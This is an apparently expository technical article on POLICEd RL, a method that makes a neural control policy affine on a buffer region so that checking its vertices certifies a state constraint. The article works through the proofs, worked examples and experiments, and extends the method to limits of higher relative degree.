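During training, the algorithm recomputes the shifts after every update because the weights have changed. Gradients pass through the shifts, so a standard optimizer can train the weights without constraints. In Balestriero and LeCun's timing tests, a training pass took 1.4 to 6.6 times as long as without POLICE. Their region was a simplex, which has n + 1 vertices in n dimensions, the fewest of any polytope. A box has 2ⁿ vertices, and the extra computation grows in proportion to the number of vertices.

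After training, the user computes the shifts one last time and adds them to the stored biases. The result is an ordinary network of the same size, so running it takes no extra computation, unlike running a policy with a safety filter.

Training, not POLICE, determines which affine function the network has on the region, and that function may be dangerous. The original algorithm also handles only one region. Ataei, Cheong and Butscher (2025) later removed this limit in *mPOLICE*.

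### The buffer and the repulsion condition

In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) apply the algorithm to control. They address the same problem they later posed for high relative degree, but with r = 1. They assume that the states of interest fill a polytope X, such as a box of positions and speeds, and that the permitted inputs form a bounded convex set U.

The buffer is the strip of X next to the limit:

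{ x in X : y_max − w ≤ Cx ≤ y_max }.

The buffer has width w in y and covers the full range of every other coordinate, so a trajectory that starts below it has to cross it to reach the limit. Since the buffer is a slice of a polytope between two parallel planes, it is also a polytope, and POLICE can make the policy affine on it.

That leaves the plant, which may be as curved as it likes. To measure how curved, let ℓ(x, u) = p·x + q·u + c be any affine function of the state and input. An approximation measure is a number ε ≥ 0 for which some choice of ℓ satisfies

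|C f(x, u) − ℓ(x, u)| ≤ ε  for every x in the buffer and every u in U.

C f(x, u) is ẏ, so ε bounds how far the speed of approach differs from an affine function. If one value of ε works, so does any larger one. The definition covers all permitted inputs, so ε doesn't depend on the policy and the designer can set it before training.

The repulsion condition requires, at each vertex v of the buffer,

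C f(v, π_θ(v)) ≤ −2ε.

By the theorem, if this holds at every vertex, then every trajectory that starts with y < y_max and remains in X keeps y < y_max throughout. Checking the condition requires ε and one reading of ẏ at each vertex, but not f or even ℓ.

### From the vertices to the whole buffer

The proof spends one ε on leaving the real plant for its affine approximation and the other on coming back.

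At a vertex, ẏ is at most −2ε, and ℓ differs from ẏ by at most ε. So ℓ(v, π_θ(v)) ≤ −ε.

On the buffer, π_θ is affine in x, and substituting it into ℓ makes ℓ(x, π_θ(x)) affine in x too. Since ℓ(x, π_θ(x)) is at most −ε at every vertex of the buffer, it is at most −ε throughout the buffer.

The real ẏ at that point exceeds ℓ by at most ε, which gives ẏ ≤ 0 everywhere in the buffer.

Suppose a trajectory reached the limit. It would have spent the last stretch before that moment inside the buffer, and y would have risen over that stretch. By the mean value theorem, ẏ would have been positive at some instant during the stretch, which contradicts ẏ ≤ 0.

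The example of a boat on a river shows that the factor of 2 can be necessary. The boat must stay upstream of a weir. Its engine sets its velocity through the water, u (positive downstream), and the current adds to it. The current is 8z(1 − z) m/s, where z is the boat's position across the river, from 0 at one bank to 1 at the other. The current is zero at the banks and 2 m/s in midstream.

The buffer is a rectangle spanning the river just above the weir, with all four corners on the banks. The best affine approximation of ẏ is u + 1, which is wrong by at most 1 m/s, so ε = 1. The repulsion condition requires the boat to head upstream at 2 m/s or more at each corner, where there is no current. A policy that sets u = −2 everywhere in the buffer just meets this condition, and it holds the boat still in midstream. If the margin were only one ε, the policy u = −1 would also meet the condition,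 and the current would carry a boat in midstream over the weir at 1 m/s.

The river example also shows a drawback of the affine policy. A sensible pilot would use the engine hard in midstream and hardly at all near the banks. An affine policy can't do that, because its input at the midpoint between two corners is the average of its inputs at those corners. To produce enough thrust in midstream, it has to use the engine hard at the banks too.

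The buffer is mostly unusable. Because ẏ ≤ 0 throughout the buffer, the mean value argument also applies at its near edge, so a boat that starts upstream of the buffer never passes that edge, and the working limit is y_max − w. A control barrier function sacrifices less space because it lets the boat keep approaching y_max at a speed that shrinks to zero there.

Control theorists used vertices in this way long before anyone combined them with neural policies. In *A Control Problem for Affine Dynamical Systems on a Full-Dimensional Simplex*, Habets and van Schuppen used linear inequalities on the inputs at the vertices to determine when affine feedback can steer a known affine system to a chosen face of a simplex. POLICEd RL also allows for an unknown plant that isn't affine, and it lets the network learn anything outside the buffer.

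### Sampled time

Simulators for reinforcement learning usually don't report ẏ. They move the state forward by a time step δt and return the result. The discrete-time version of the theorem therefore replaces the repulsion condition with

y_{k+1} − y_k ≤ −2ε·δt  from every vertex.

To check it, the user resets the simulator to each vertex, runs the policy for one step and compares two values of y. This is easy in a simulator that accepts any state. It is harder on a real robot, because half the corners of a box-shaped buffer lie on the limit, often at extreme values of the other coordinates.

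In discrete time, the state may jump over the buffer, so the theorem also requires w to be at least the largest increase in y that one step can produce from any safe state under the policy. If the boat can do 3 m/s through the water and the controller acts every half second, it can travel (3 + 2) × 0.5 = 2.5 metres downstream in one step, so the buffer must be at least 2.5 metres deep. The state then cannot cross the limit, because a step that crossed it would have to start inside the buffer, where no step increases y. The result covers only the sampled instants, not the motion between them.

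Bouvier and colleagues first illustrate this with a point that moves in a unit square, in steps of 0.1 seconds, towards a target at (0.9, 0.9). A line at height 0.7, running from the middle of the square to its right-hand edge, blocks the way. The buffer is the strip of depth 0.1 below the line. The motion is linear, so ε = 0, and the check is that the point doesn't rise from any of the buffer's four corners. The trained policy pushes the point down and around the end of the line. The proof doesn't rule out crossing the line from above. Bouvier and colleagues rely on the reward to discourage this, since crossing downwards would take the point away from its target.

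### Whether a suitable policy exists, and whether training finds it

The repulsion condition may be impossible to meet. A boat whose engine manages only 1.5 m/s can't hold its position in midstream, whatever its policy. Bouvier and colleagues show how to find this out before training. On the buffer, the policy has the form u = Dx + e, with a matrix D and a vector e. They look for values of D and e that satisfy two conditions at every vertex v:

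p·v + q·(Dv + e) + c ≤ −ε  and  Dv + e is in U.

If U has flat sides, both conditions are linear in D and e, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For the boat, the first condition is u + 1 ≤ −1, or u ≤ −2, and the program has a solution only if the engine can reach at least 2 m/s. Because U is convex, if the inputs at all the vertices are permitted, the inputs throughout the buffer are too.

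Unlike the theorem, this test uses the fitted function ℓ. Any policy that meets the repulsion condition also solves the program, but a solution can fail the repulsion condition and still be safe, so the paper slightly overstates the link when it calls the test equivalent to finding a policy that satisfies the theorem. For example, suppose the current were 2 m/s at the banks and zero in midstream. ℓ and ε would be the same as before, and u = −2 would solve the program. At the corners ẏ would be 0, which fails the requirement of −2, but the policy would still be safe because ẏ would be at most 0 everywhere in the buffer.

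Even when a suitable policy exists, training may not find it. Training alternates between two phases. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning, with some episodes starting inside the buffer, and it continues until the average reward passes a threshold. The second resets the plant to randomly chosen vertices and runs a single step from each. It stores only the steps that fail the condition, with a negative reward, and updates the policy on them. These updates often lower the reward, and the updates in the first phase often break the condition, so training repeats both phases until the policy meets both goals.

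In practice, Bouvier and colleagues start with a buffer of size zero and enlarge it in stages, and they begin about one in ten training episodes inside it. They apply POLICE only to the policy network, not to the second network that some algorithms train to estimate future reward.

To keep the inputs within their limits, the method penalizes excessive inputs. It avoids the usual final tanh layer, which is curved and would destroy the affine structure, and it avoids clipping the output, which adds new borders between pieces. However, clipping would do no harm once the unclipped inputs at all the vertices are within their limits, because it would then change nothing inside the buffer.

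The guarantee applies only to the finished policy. During training, the plant may violate the limit any number of times. Mestres and colleagues point out that constrained-cost methods generally don't guarantee safety throughout learning either. If training doesn't converge, the vertex check doesn't pass, so the failure can't go unnoticed. Bouvier (2024), in *An Overview of "POLICEd RL"*, reports that convergence was not a problem in their experiments.

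The method has two other weaknesses. If the estimate of ε is too low, the check can pass even though the theorem doesn't apply. Bouvier and colleagues fit ℓ to sampled transitions by least squares and advise overestimating ε, but samples alone don't prove an upper bound. The number of vertices also grows quickly with dimension. A box has 16 in four dimensions, 1,024 in ten and about a million in twenty, and POLICE must pass all of them through the network at every training update.

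### The 2024 experiments

The first realistic test used the inverted pendulum from OpenAI's Gym, a pole hinged on a cart that the policy pushes left or right. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle φ and angular velocity φ̇. A force on the cart changes φ̇ only through its derivative, so a limit on φ̇ has relative degree 1. The constraint was φ̇ ≤ 0 whenever φ is between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, so a pole leaning that far must not lean any further.

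Bouvier and colleagues estimated from random samples that φ̇ can rise by up to about 1.03 rad/s in one 0.02-second step, and they used this estimate to set the buffer's width. Their fit gave ε ≈ 0.7 rad/s². With these values, the condition requires φ̇ to fall by at least 0.028 rad/s in one step from each of the buffer's 16 corners.

They trained two policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one with the affine buffer (the POLICEd policy) and one without. Both had the same training phases and penalties, and both reached the maximum reward. The POLICEd policy met the condition over the whole buffer at episode 1,180, and training stopped there. The ordinary policy never did, and its reward dropped sharply during the constraint phase.

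The guarantee applies only to a pole that is already swinging back when its angle is between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, and ensures that the pole doesn't reverse direction in that range. This is narrower than keeping the pole up, because a pole that falls past 0.1 radians enters the range with φ̇ > 0 and violates the constraint immediately, without ever having been in the buffer.

The second test was a simulated KUKA arm with seven joints. The policy set the change in each joint angle at every step, and the arm's tip had to reach a target just below a forbidden box. The state had ten components: the seven joint angles and the three coordinates of the tip. Bouvier and colleagues trained the POLICEd policy with TD3, another standard algorithm, and compared it with three others:

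- plain TD3, with the same penalty for violations
- CPO, the constrained-cost method of Achiam and colleagues
- PPO-Barrier, which learns a barrier function along with the policy

They ran each finished policy for 500 episodes from random starting poses. The last two rows of the table show ablations trained without a penalty for entering the box.

| Method | Reached target | Reached target without violation | Episodes without violation | Average reward |
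|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% | −16.2 |
| PPO-Barrier | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% | −41.3 |
| CPO | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% | −96.7 |
| TD3 | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% | −45.2 |
| POLICEd, no penalty in training | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% | −70.1 |
| TD3, no penalty in training | 99.8% | 48.8% | 53.4% | −45.7 |

CPO's second place for safety means little because its arm hardly ever reached the target, so PPO-Barrier was the serious competitor. The paper's text reports a 40% margin for POLICEd RL in completing the task without violating the constraint, but its lead over PPO-Barrier in the table is 7.2 percentage points. POLICEd RL also trained for about 150,000 simulator steps, compared with 250,000 for PPO-Barrier. CPO ran for 4 million steps on average and often failed to converge.

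The ablations show that the affine buffer doesn't make a policy safe by itself. Without the penalty, the POLICEd policy avoided the box in only 41.6% of episodes, fewer than TD3 without the penalty. This is expected, because POLICE only makes the policy affine in the buffer, and whether the affine piece steers away from the limit depends on the reward.

The paper adds that removing the penalty badly hurts both POLICEd and TD3 policies, but its table supports this only for POLICEd. Without the penalty, TD3 completed four times as many episodes safely, with almost the same average reward. Some of this gain may be due to luck in training. In another row of the table, TD3 was both trained and scored without the penalty, and 69.2% of episodes were free of violations, compared with 53.4% above. Scoring can't change how the arm moves, so unless the two tests differed in some other way, two training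 runs of the same method may differ by 16 points.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the 100% measured for the arm. It requires a single affine limit, which a box is not, and the paper reports no ε for this experiment. The seven joint angles also determine where the tip is, so most corners of a box-shaped region in the ten coordinates are combinations the arm can't reach, and no simulator could run a step from them. According to the coordinates in the paper's appendix, the buffer extends 4 centimetres above the forbidden box and 1 centimetre to each side, but its lower face coincides with that of the box, leaving no margin on the side where the target is. The result is still good statistical evidence, since observing no violations in 500 episodes implies with 95% confidence that the true rate for such starting poses is below about 0.6%.

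### Why the input must act on the first derivative

Bouvier and colleagues prove that the method depends on r = 1. Their proof concerns the first inequality of the linear program, p·v + q·(Dv + e) + c ≤ −ε. If q is not zero, a large enough constant input in the right direction satisfies it at every vertex, although the input limits may rule out an input that large. If q is zero, the policy has no effect on the inequality, which becomes p·v + c ≤ −ε and holds at every vertex only if the plant moves away from the limit by itself.

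For the robot that takes acceleration commands, ẏ is its speed. At a vertex where the speed is 10 m/s, the repulsion condition becomes 10 ≤ 0, which no policy can satisfy. Removing all states with positive speed from the buffer would make the check pass. But as Bouvier and colleagues note in their later paper on high relative degree, the buffer would then contain only states already moving away from the limit, so it would exclude any robot heading towards it.

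Sampling can hide the problem. Over one step with constant acceleration u, the robot's position changes by v·δt + ½u·δt², so the input slightly affects the next y, and a fit to sampled data may return a small nonzero q. The program would then have a mathematical solution, but not a practical one. With δt = 0.02 seconds and a speed of 1 m/s, keeping y from increasing within a single step requires a deceleration of 100 m/s². Bouvier and colleagues advise working out r from first principles and giving the fitted function the same relative degree, which also keeps ε small.

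They also tested the pendulum policy on a limit of relative degree 2, without any guarantee. The task was to keep the pole within 0.2 radians of upright, starting from many combinations of angle and angular velocity. From some of these, such as a pole at 0.2 radians that was still falling, no policy could succeed. The POLICEd policy kept the pole up from a larger set of starting states than the ordinary PPO policy, and from a much larger set than the buffer. A falling pole has φ̇ > 0, which puts it outside the buffer, so this success came from what the network had learned in a region where nobody had checked any condition.

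## The guarantee for relative degree two and above

The repulsion condition can't work when r is 2 or more, because it rules out every state that is still approaching the limit. Bouvier and colleagues' method, High Relative Degree POLICEd RL, lets the buffer contain approaching states and requires the policy to slow them down. The buffer permits some approach speed at its far edge and none at the limit.

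### Coordinates and the sloping bound

A buffer that restricts speeds as well as positions needs coordinates in which both appear. Bouvier and colleagues therefore replace the state x with a list s of the same length:

s = (y, ẏ, ÿ, …, y^(r−1), remaining coordinates).

The first r entries of s are the constrained quantity and its generalized inertia. The policy network takes s as input instead of x. The method assumes that the designer can write down an invertible map T from x to s without knowing f.

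Bouvier and colleagues call this assumption mild, and at r = 2 it usually is. A robot simulator already reports each joint's angle and speed, so for a limit on one angle T only has to reorder the list. At r = 3 the assumption is harder to satisfy, because s then includes ÿ, and a joint's acceleration depends on mass and friction, which belong to the unknown f. A sensor might measure the acceleration, but to check a chosen corner of the buffer, the designer also needs the inverse map, which gives the torque that produces a chosen acceleration.

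The buffer starts at y_min, so its width is w = y_max − y_min. Let ẏ_max be the highest approach speed it permits. The central inequality is

ẏ ≤ β(y_max − y), with β = ẏ_max / w.

The vehicle from the first section has its limit at y = 0 and can brake at up to 5 m/s². If the buffer is 20 metres wide and ẏ_max is 10 m/s, then β is 0.5 per second. The bound limits the speed to 10 m/s at 20 metres from the limit, 5 m/s at 10 metres and 1 m/s at 2 metres. With a lower bound of zero on the speed, the buffer is the triangle with corners (−20 m, 0 m/s), (−20 m, 10 m/s) and (0 m, 0 m/s).

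For r = 2, the input acts on ÿ, so one sloping bound is enough. For higher r, the buffer also has to restrict the derivatives between ẏ and the one that the input reaches. Bouvier and colleagues get these bounds by differentiating the first. Differentiating ẏ ≤ β(y_max − y) gives ÿ ≤ −βẏ, differentiating again gives a bound on the third derivative, and in general

s_(k+1) ≤ −β·s_k  for k = 2, …, r − 1.

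An inequality between two functions doesn't normally imply the same inequality between their derivatives. That isn't a problem here, because differentiation is only a way to choose which bounds to impose. The proof later integrates those bounds to get back to the original inequality.

Each of the first r coordinates also has a fixed lower bound, and the remaining coordinates must lie in a polytope P that the designer chooses, such as a box. All these bounds are affine in s, so the buffer is a polytope and POLICE can make the policy affine on it.

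### The dissipation condition and the theorem

At each vertex v of the buffer, the dissipation condition requires

y^(r) ≤ −2ε − β·v_r,

where the left-hand side is the plant's response at v under the policy, and v_r is the value of y^(r−1) at that vertex. For r = 2 the condition is ÿ ≤ −2ε − βẏ, so a faster approach requires harder braking.

As before, ε measures how far the plant departs from affine behaviour, but it now concerns y^(r) instead of ẏ. It also has to cover only the inputs that the policy chooses in the buffer, whereas for r = 1 it had to cover every permitted input. This can make ε much smaller for a plant whose response is strongly nonlinear in its input. However, ε now depends on the policy, so an estimate made early in training may be wrong for the finished network.

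The theorem has five hypotheses:

- The policy is affine on the buffer.
- ε is a valid approximation measure there.
- The dissipation condition holds at every vertex.
- At some time t₀, the trajectory is strictly below every upper bound: y < y_max, ẏ < β(y_max − y), and s_(k+1) < −β·s_k for k = 2, …, r − 1.
- From t₀ until a later time t₁, the first r coordinates stay at or above their lower bounds and the remaining coordinates stay in P.

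The conclusion is that the trajectory stays strictly below every upper bound until t₁. In particular, y < y_max.

For the vehicle, ε is zero because the acceleration is the input. The condition requires ÿ ≤ 0 at the two corners where the vehicle is at rest and ÿ ≤ −5 m/s² at the corner where it moves at 10 m/s. The policy u = −0.5ẏ satisfies all three requirements with equality, and braking at a constant 5 m/s² also satisfies them.

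### The proof for r = 2

The vertex argument for r = 1 carries over, with ÿ + βẏ in place of ẏ. This sum is at most −2ε at every vertex. Since βẏ is itself affine in s, adding it does not change ε, so

ÿ + βẏ ≤ 0  throughout the buffer.

Let g = ẏ + βy. Its rate of change is ÿ + βẏ, so g cannot increase while the trajectory is in the buffer. The sloping bound can be rewritten as g ≤ βy_max, and the trajectory satisfies it strictly at time t₀.

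Suppose the trajectory later reached the sloping bound. Until the first moment it did, it was in the buffer, so g had not risen above its starting value, which was less than βy_max. But g equals βy_max on the bound, which is a contradiction.

The trajectory also can't reach the limit without meeting the sloping bound. If y reached y_max from below, ẏ could not be negative at that moment, so g would be at least βy_max. Therefore y < y_max for as long as the last hypothesis holds.

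Bouvier and colleagues reach the same conclusion by solving the differential inequalities explicitly, which gives

y_max − y(t) ≥ (y_max − y(t₀))·e^(−β(t − t₀)).

A vehicle that enters the 20-metre buffer is therefore still at least 2.7 metres from the limit after 4 seconds. The paper's proof has two small flaws. It applies ÿ ≤ −βẏ along the whole trajectory before showing that the trajectory stays in the buffer. The argument about the first moment of contact fills that gap. One line also contains an extra factor e^(−β(t − t₀)) that makes the inequality false, but the proof works without the factor.

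### The same argument as a picture

Bouvier and colleagues illustrate the method with a phase portrait, a graph with y on the horizontal axis and ẏ on the vertical axis. Each point is a state, and a trajectory is a curve. Above the horizontal axis, ẏ is positive and curves run right, towards the limit, while below it they run left.

The limit is a vertical line at y_max. The buffer is a right triangle to its left, with its base on the horizontal axis and its vertical side at y_min. The hypotenuse has slope −β and meets the base at the limit. A trajectory approaching the limit enters the buffer through the vertical side.

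Inside the triangle, the slope of a trajectory is ÿ/ẏ, and the dissipation condition makes this at most −β. Every approaching trajectory therefore descends at least as steeply as the sloping side and can't cross it. The trajectory moves down towards the base. If it reaches the base, the vehicle has stopped, and below the base the vehicle is moving away from the limit.

The theorem does not cover states above the sloping side. Some of them lead to an unavoidable violation, and others are harmless but lie outside the triangle because its side is straight.

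### What the last hypothesis leaves out

The policy doesn't enforce the lower bounds or the polytope P, so a trajectory may leave the buffer through one of those sides, and the theorem then stops applying. At r = 2, leaving through a lower bound is only a minor problem. A trajectory that leaves through y_min has moved back from the limit, and the theorem applies again if it returns with ẏ below ẏ_max. A trajectory that leaves through the base has turned away from the limit, and it can't turn back while y remains between y_min and y_max, because ÿ ≤ 0 on the base.

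More seriously, the guarantee holds only while the state stays inside the polytope P. Suppose the vehicle's state includes the temperature of its brakes, and P runs from 0 to 400 °C. The vertex check covers those two temperatures, and the theorem covers the ones between. But braking heats the brakes. If they pass 400 °C before the vehicle stops, the guarantee ends, and the brakes may be too weak above that temperature. Bouvier and colleagues advise choosing bounds wide enough to contain every trajectory that needs protection. However, widening P can raise the smallest valid ε but never lower it, and a larger ε requires harder braking at every vertex.

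### Higher relative degree

For r = 3, the buffer requires ÿ ≤ −βẏ as well as the sloping bound on speed, and the dissipation condition applies to the third derivative. The vertex argument is unchanged and gives y^(3) + βÿ ≤ 0 throughout the buffer. So ÿ + βẏ cannot increase, and because it was negative at t₀, it stays negative. Since ÿ + βẏ is the derivative of ẏ + βy, ẏ + βy cannot increase either, and the rest of the proof is the same as for r = 2.

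Each further derivative adds one such step. The condition at the vertices stops s_r + β·s_(r−1) from increasing, so it stays negative. This in turn stops s_(r−1) + β·s_(r−2) from increasing, and so on down to ẏ + βy.

The induction is sound, but the hypothesis about t₀ becomes much stronger. At r = 3 the trajectory must satisfy ÿ < −βẏ when it enters the buffer, so it must already be decelerating at more than β times its speed. A vehicle that reaches y_min at a constant speed is not in the buffer. The policy therefore has to begin braking outside the buffer, where nobody has checked any condition.

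Many of the excluded states are easy to keep safe. *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* gives a test for such states when the model is known. It finds a braking value of the r-th derivative that the input can produce at every safe state, then predicts y as a polynomial in time under that constant value. The state passes if the polynomial never exceeds the limit. For example, consider a vehicle cruising at 6 m/s that can reduce its acceleration by 3 m/s² each second. Its speed after t seconds is 6 − 1.5t², so it stops after 2 seconds and 8 metres. If the limit is 20 metres away, the vehicle stops 12 metres short of it, but no choice of β puts this state in the r = 3 buffer.

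Both simulations in the paper by Bouvier and colleagues have r = 2, so they don't test this part of the theorem.

### Counting the vertices

Every vertex costs a query to the plant and adds to the work POLICE does at each training update. In an appendix, Bouvier and colleagues count the vertices for the case where each lower bound is as high as it can be without ever exceeding the upper bound. For r = 2 this means a lower bound of zero on ẏ, and for r = 3 a further lower bound of −βẏ_max on ÿ. The number of vertices is then

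F_(r+2) × (number of vertices of P),

where F is the Fibonacci sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …, starting from F₀ = 0.

The sequence appears because the sloping bounds make some corners merge. Adding a coordinate normally turns each existing corner into two, one with the new coordinate at its lower bound and one with it at its upper bound. If the previous coordinate is at its overall maximum, the two bounds coincide and the corner produces only one. At r = 2, the corner at y_min allows speeds from 0 to ẏ_max and produces two corners, while the corner at y_max allows only zero speed and produces one. This gives three corners for r = 2, and the same rule gives five for r = 3 and eight for r = 4, compared with four, eight and sixteen for a box.

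A pole on a cart has four state components. For a limit on the pole's angle, the angle and its rate of change form the triangle. The cart's position and velocity form a rectangle, so the buffer has 3 × 4 = 12 vertices. If the designer lowers the bound on ẏ below zero to keep retreating states in the buffer, the triangle becomes a four-sided figure and the total rises to 16.

The Fibonacci factor removes few vertices compared with the number that P adds. An arm with seven joints under torque control has 14 state components, and for a limit on one joint's angle, P covers 12 of them. If P is a box, the buffer has 3 × 2¹² = 12,288 vertices. The theorem also allows other shapes, such as a 12-dimensional simplex, which has only 13 vertices and would reduce the total to 39. However, a simplex large enough to contain the box extends far beyond it in some directions, into states where the arm may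 behave quite differently or the simulator may not run.

### The relation to high-order barrier functions

Bouvier and colleagues say backstepping inspired their approach, but they don't explain how the approach relates to the HOCBF chain. The two are closely connected, and the connection follows directly from the definitions.

Take h = y_max − y and give the first function in the chain the linear gain β. Then

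ψ₁ = ḣ + βh = β(y_max − y) − ẏ,

so the sloping bound is exactly ψ₁ ≥ 0. For r = 2, the HOCBF condition with a second gain k is dψ₁/dt + kψ₁ ≥ 0. Written out, it is

ÿ ≤ −βẏ + k(β(y_max − y) − ẏ).

With k = 0, this is the inequality the dissipation condition establishes throughout the buffer. For higher r, setting every gain after the first to zero in the same chain gives the bounds s_(k+1) ≤ −β·s_k.

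The definition in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* requires positive gains, so it excludes a zero gain. However, a zero gain gives a stricter condition. Since ψ₁ is nonnegative in the buffer, a policy that satisfies the inequality with k = 0 also satisfies it for every positive k.

Barrier methods were once equally strict. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions* that older definitions required the barrier function not to decrease anywhere in the safe set. This makes the safe set invariant, but it also makes every smaller set on which the function exceeds some positive level invariant. They call such conditions stronger than necessary, which motivated the looser modern definition.

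The dissipation condition is of the older kind, with ψ₁ as the barrier function. Every line in the phase portrait parallel to the sloping side therefore acts as a barrier, and a trajectory that enters with speed ẏ₀ can travel at most ẏ₀/β into the buffer. If the vehicle enters at 5 m/s instead of 10, it never gets past the middle of the buffer, 10 metres from the limit. If it stops 15 metres from the limit, it can't creep forward and has to reverse out of the buffer and enter again.

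The overdamped system in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* shows why. With gains β and 0, one of its two roots is zero, so the distance to the limit settles at a constant value instead of shrinking to zero.

### A weaker condition that the vertices can still certify

Nothing in the vertex argument requires k = 0. The right-hand side of the weaker inequality is affine in s for any fixed k, so one could check

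ÿ ≤ −2ε − βẏ + k(β(y_max − y) − ẏ)  at each vertex

and conclude, by the same argument, that the inequality without the 2ε holds throughout the buffer. It gives dψ₁/dt ≥ −kψ₁, so ψ₁(t) ≥ ψ₁(t₀)e^(−k(t − t₀)). This is positive whenever ψ₁(t₀) is, which again gives y < y_max. With k = 0.5 per second, the vehicle stopped 15 metres from the limit may now accelerate towards it at up to 3.75 m/s².

Both ends of the sloping side have ψ₁ = 0, so the added term doesn't change the requirement at those vertices. It loosens the requirement only at the corner where y = y_min and the speed is zero. The requirement there becomes ÿ ≤ −2ε + kẏ_max, which any policy meets if k is large enough. For the pole on a cart, this leaves eight vertices to check instead of twelve.

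A very large k is a poor choice in practice because it allows ψ₁ to shrink very quickly. If the controller updates every δt seconds, the state may then cross the sloping side between updates unless k·δt is well below 1.

At r = 3 a positive gain also helps with entry. The buffer's bound on acceleration becomes ÿ ≤ −βẏ + k(β(y_max − y) − ẏ), which no longer excludes every vehicle travelling at constant speed. With β and k both 0.5 per second, a vehicle cruising at 6 m/s satisfies the bound if it is at least 24 metres from the limit. The shape is still a polytope, so the vertex argument applies, but the Fibonacci count no longer does.

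### The cost of exponential braking

The hardest requirement is at the corner where the vehicle enters at top speed. There the dissipation condition demands a deceleration of at least

βẏ_max + 2ε = ẏ_max²/w + 2ε.

A vehicle braking at a constant rate needs a deceleration of only ẏ_max²/(2w) to stop from ẏ_max within the distance w. Even with ε = 0, the buffer requires twice that deceleration at that corner. For example, a vehicle that can brake at no more than 2.5 m/s² can just stop from 10 m/s in 20 metres, but no policy for it can pass the check, which requires 5 m/s². A policy could pass if the buffer were 40 metres wide or the top speed were about 7.1 m/s.

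The factor of two comes from the straight side. A trajectory that follows it loses speed in proportion to its speed, so it brakes hardest at the start and more gently as it slows. The stopping-distance test of Chen and colleagues has a curved boundary, ẏ² = 2u_max(y_max − y), along which the vehicle brakes fully throughout. With maximum braking of 5 m/s² and a width of 20 metres, the vehicle can enter at up to 14.1 m/s under that test, compared with 10 m/s under the triangle. By area in the phase portrait, the triangle contains about 53% of the approaching states from which the vehicle could still stop. This percentage is the same for any width and braking limit, as long as ε = 0 and the designer chooses the highest ẏ_max that the brakes allow.

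The gain k doesn't help directly, because the corner that requires the most braking lies on the sloping side, where the added term is zero, but it does allow a better shape. Suppose the buffer has two sloping sides, a steep one near the limit and a shallower one further out, meeting at one third of the buffer's width from the limit. With the same 5 m/s² brakes and 20 metres, the top speed rises to about 11.5 m/s, and constant full braking satisfies the weaker condition for both sides at all four corners. With k = 0, the steep side's condition would require 10 m/s² at the far corner, even though that corner is well away from the steep side. More sides would bring the shape closer to the curve but would also add corners.

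### Whether a suitable policy exists

When inputs are limited, there may be no policy that meets the dissipation condition. Bouvier and colleagues mention this problem in a remark and rely on reinforcement learning to find a policy, which they then check with the theorem. If training never produces a policy that passes, the designer can't tell whether the algorithm failed or no such policy exists.

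Their linear program for r = 1 extends easily to this case. Let ℓ(s, u) = p·s + q·u + c be an affine fit to y^(r) that is accurate to within ε for every state in the buffer and every permitted input. On the buffer the policy has the form u = Ds + e. The designer looks for a matrix D and a vector e such that, at every vertex v,

p·v + q·(Dv + e) + c ≤ −ε − β·v_r  and  Dv + e is in U.

As before, both conditions are linear in D and e if U, the set of permitted inputs, has flat sides. If the program has a solution, the resulting affine policy satisfies y^(r) ≤ −β·s_r throughout the buffer, by the same argument as in the proof. Without input limits, a solution again exists whenever q is not zero.

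For the vehicle, a policy can take any values at the triangle's three corners, because three points determine an affine function of two variables. The program therefore splits into three tests, and the only one that matters is whether the brakes can produce a deceleration of ẏ_max²/w + ε. Suppose an unknown drag changes the acceleration by up to ε = 0.5 m/s² in either direction. With the 5 m/s² brakes and a 20-metre buffer, the highest feasible ẏ_max drops from 10 to about 9.5 m/s.

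The pole on a cart is less simple because an affine policy with one input and four state components has five adjustable numbers, which must satisfy the braking inequality at 12 vertices. Even if a suitable input exists at each vertex, there may be no single affine policy that provides one at all 12.

The program is linear only for a fixed buffer, because changing ẏ_max changes both β and the vertices. A designer can solve it for different values of ẏ_max to find the highest one that works. Adding the gain k as another unknown keeps the program linear.

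The program may find no policy even when a suitable one exists. This ε has to cover every permitted input, while the theorem needs one that covers only the policy's own inputs, and the first can be much larger if the plant's response is strongly nonlinear in its input. To prove that no suitable policy exists, the designer can look for a vertex where every permitted input leaves y^(r) above −β·v_r, because no policy can pass the check there. This takes one query per vertex if the designer knows which input brakes hardest, and the corner at y_min with top speed is the natural place to start.

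## The theorem's conditions tested on a pendulum and a shuttle landing

Bouvier and colleagues test their method on two simulated systems, both with relative degree r = 2: a pole balanced on a cart and a space shuttle landing. The theorem covers a trajectory only if the dissipation condition holds at the buffer's vertices and the trajectory enters the buffer slowly enough and stays within the ranges the designer chose. The paper omits most of the arithmetic needed to check these conditions, but readers can work it out from the paper's equations and settings, plus some elementary mechanics for the pole.

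### The pole on the cart

The pendulum experiment uses the same Gym environment as the experiment with relative degree 1, but now limits the pole's angle φ. According to the environment's documentation, Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, the policy earns 1 point for every time step the pole is within 0.2 radians of upright, and the episode ends when the pole leans further. Bouvier and colleagues constrain only one side, φ ≤ 0.2. The force on the cart acts directly on φ̈, so the relative degree r is 2. The coordinate change T only reorders the state, so the theorem's premise about T holds here.

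The buffer contains the states with

- φ between 0.1 and 0.2 rad
- φ̇ between 0 and 2 − 10φ rad/s
- the cart's position between −0.9 and 0.9 m
- the cart's velocity between −1 and 1 m/s.

The highest permitted speed is 1 rad/s and the width is 0.1 rad, so β = 10 per second. A linear regression on sampled states gave ε = 0.53 rad/s². The dissipation condition is then φ̈ ≤ −1.06 − 10φ̇. The policy must produce an angular acceleration of at most −1.06 rad/s² at the eight vertices where the pole is momentarily still, and at most −11.06 rad/s² at the four where it falls at 1 rad/s. A constant acceleration of −5 rad/s² would also stop a pole falling at 1 rad/s by 0.2 rad.

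The motor is probably strong enough. In random samples from the earlier experiment, φ̇ rose by up to 1.03 rad/s in 0.02 seconds, or about 50 rad/s², and the plant is nearly symmetric between left and right. A constant force that satisfies the condition at the fast vertices could also satisfy it at the other eight, so a suitable affine policy very likely exists.

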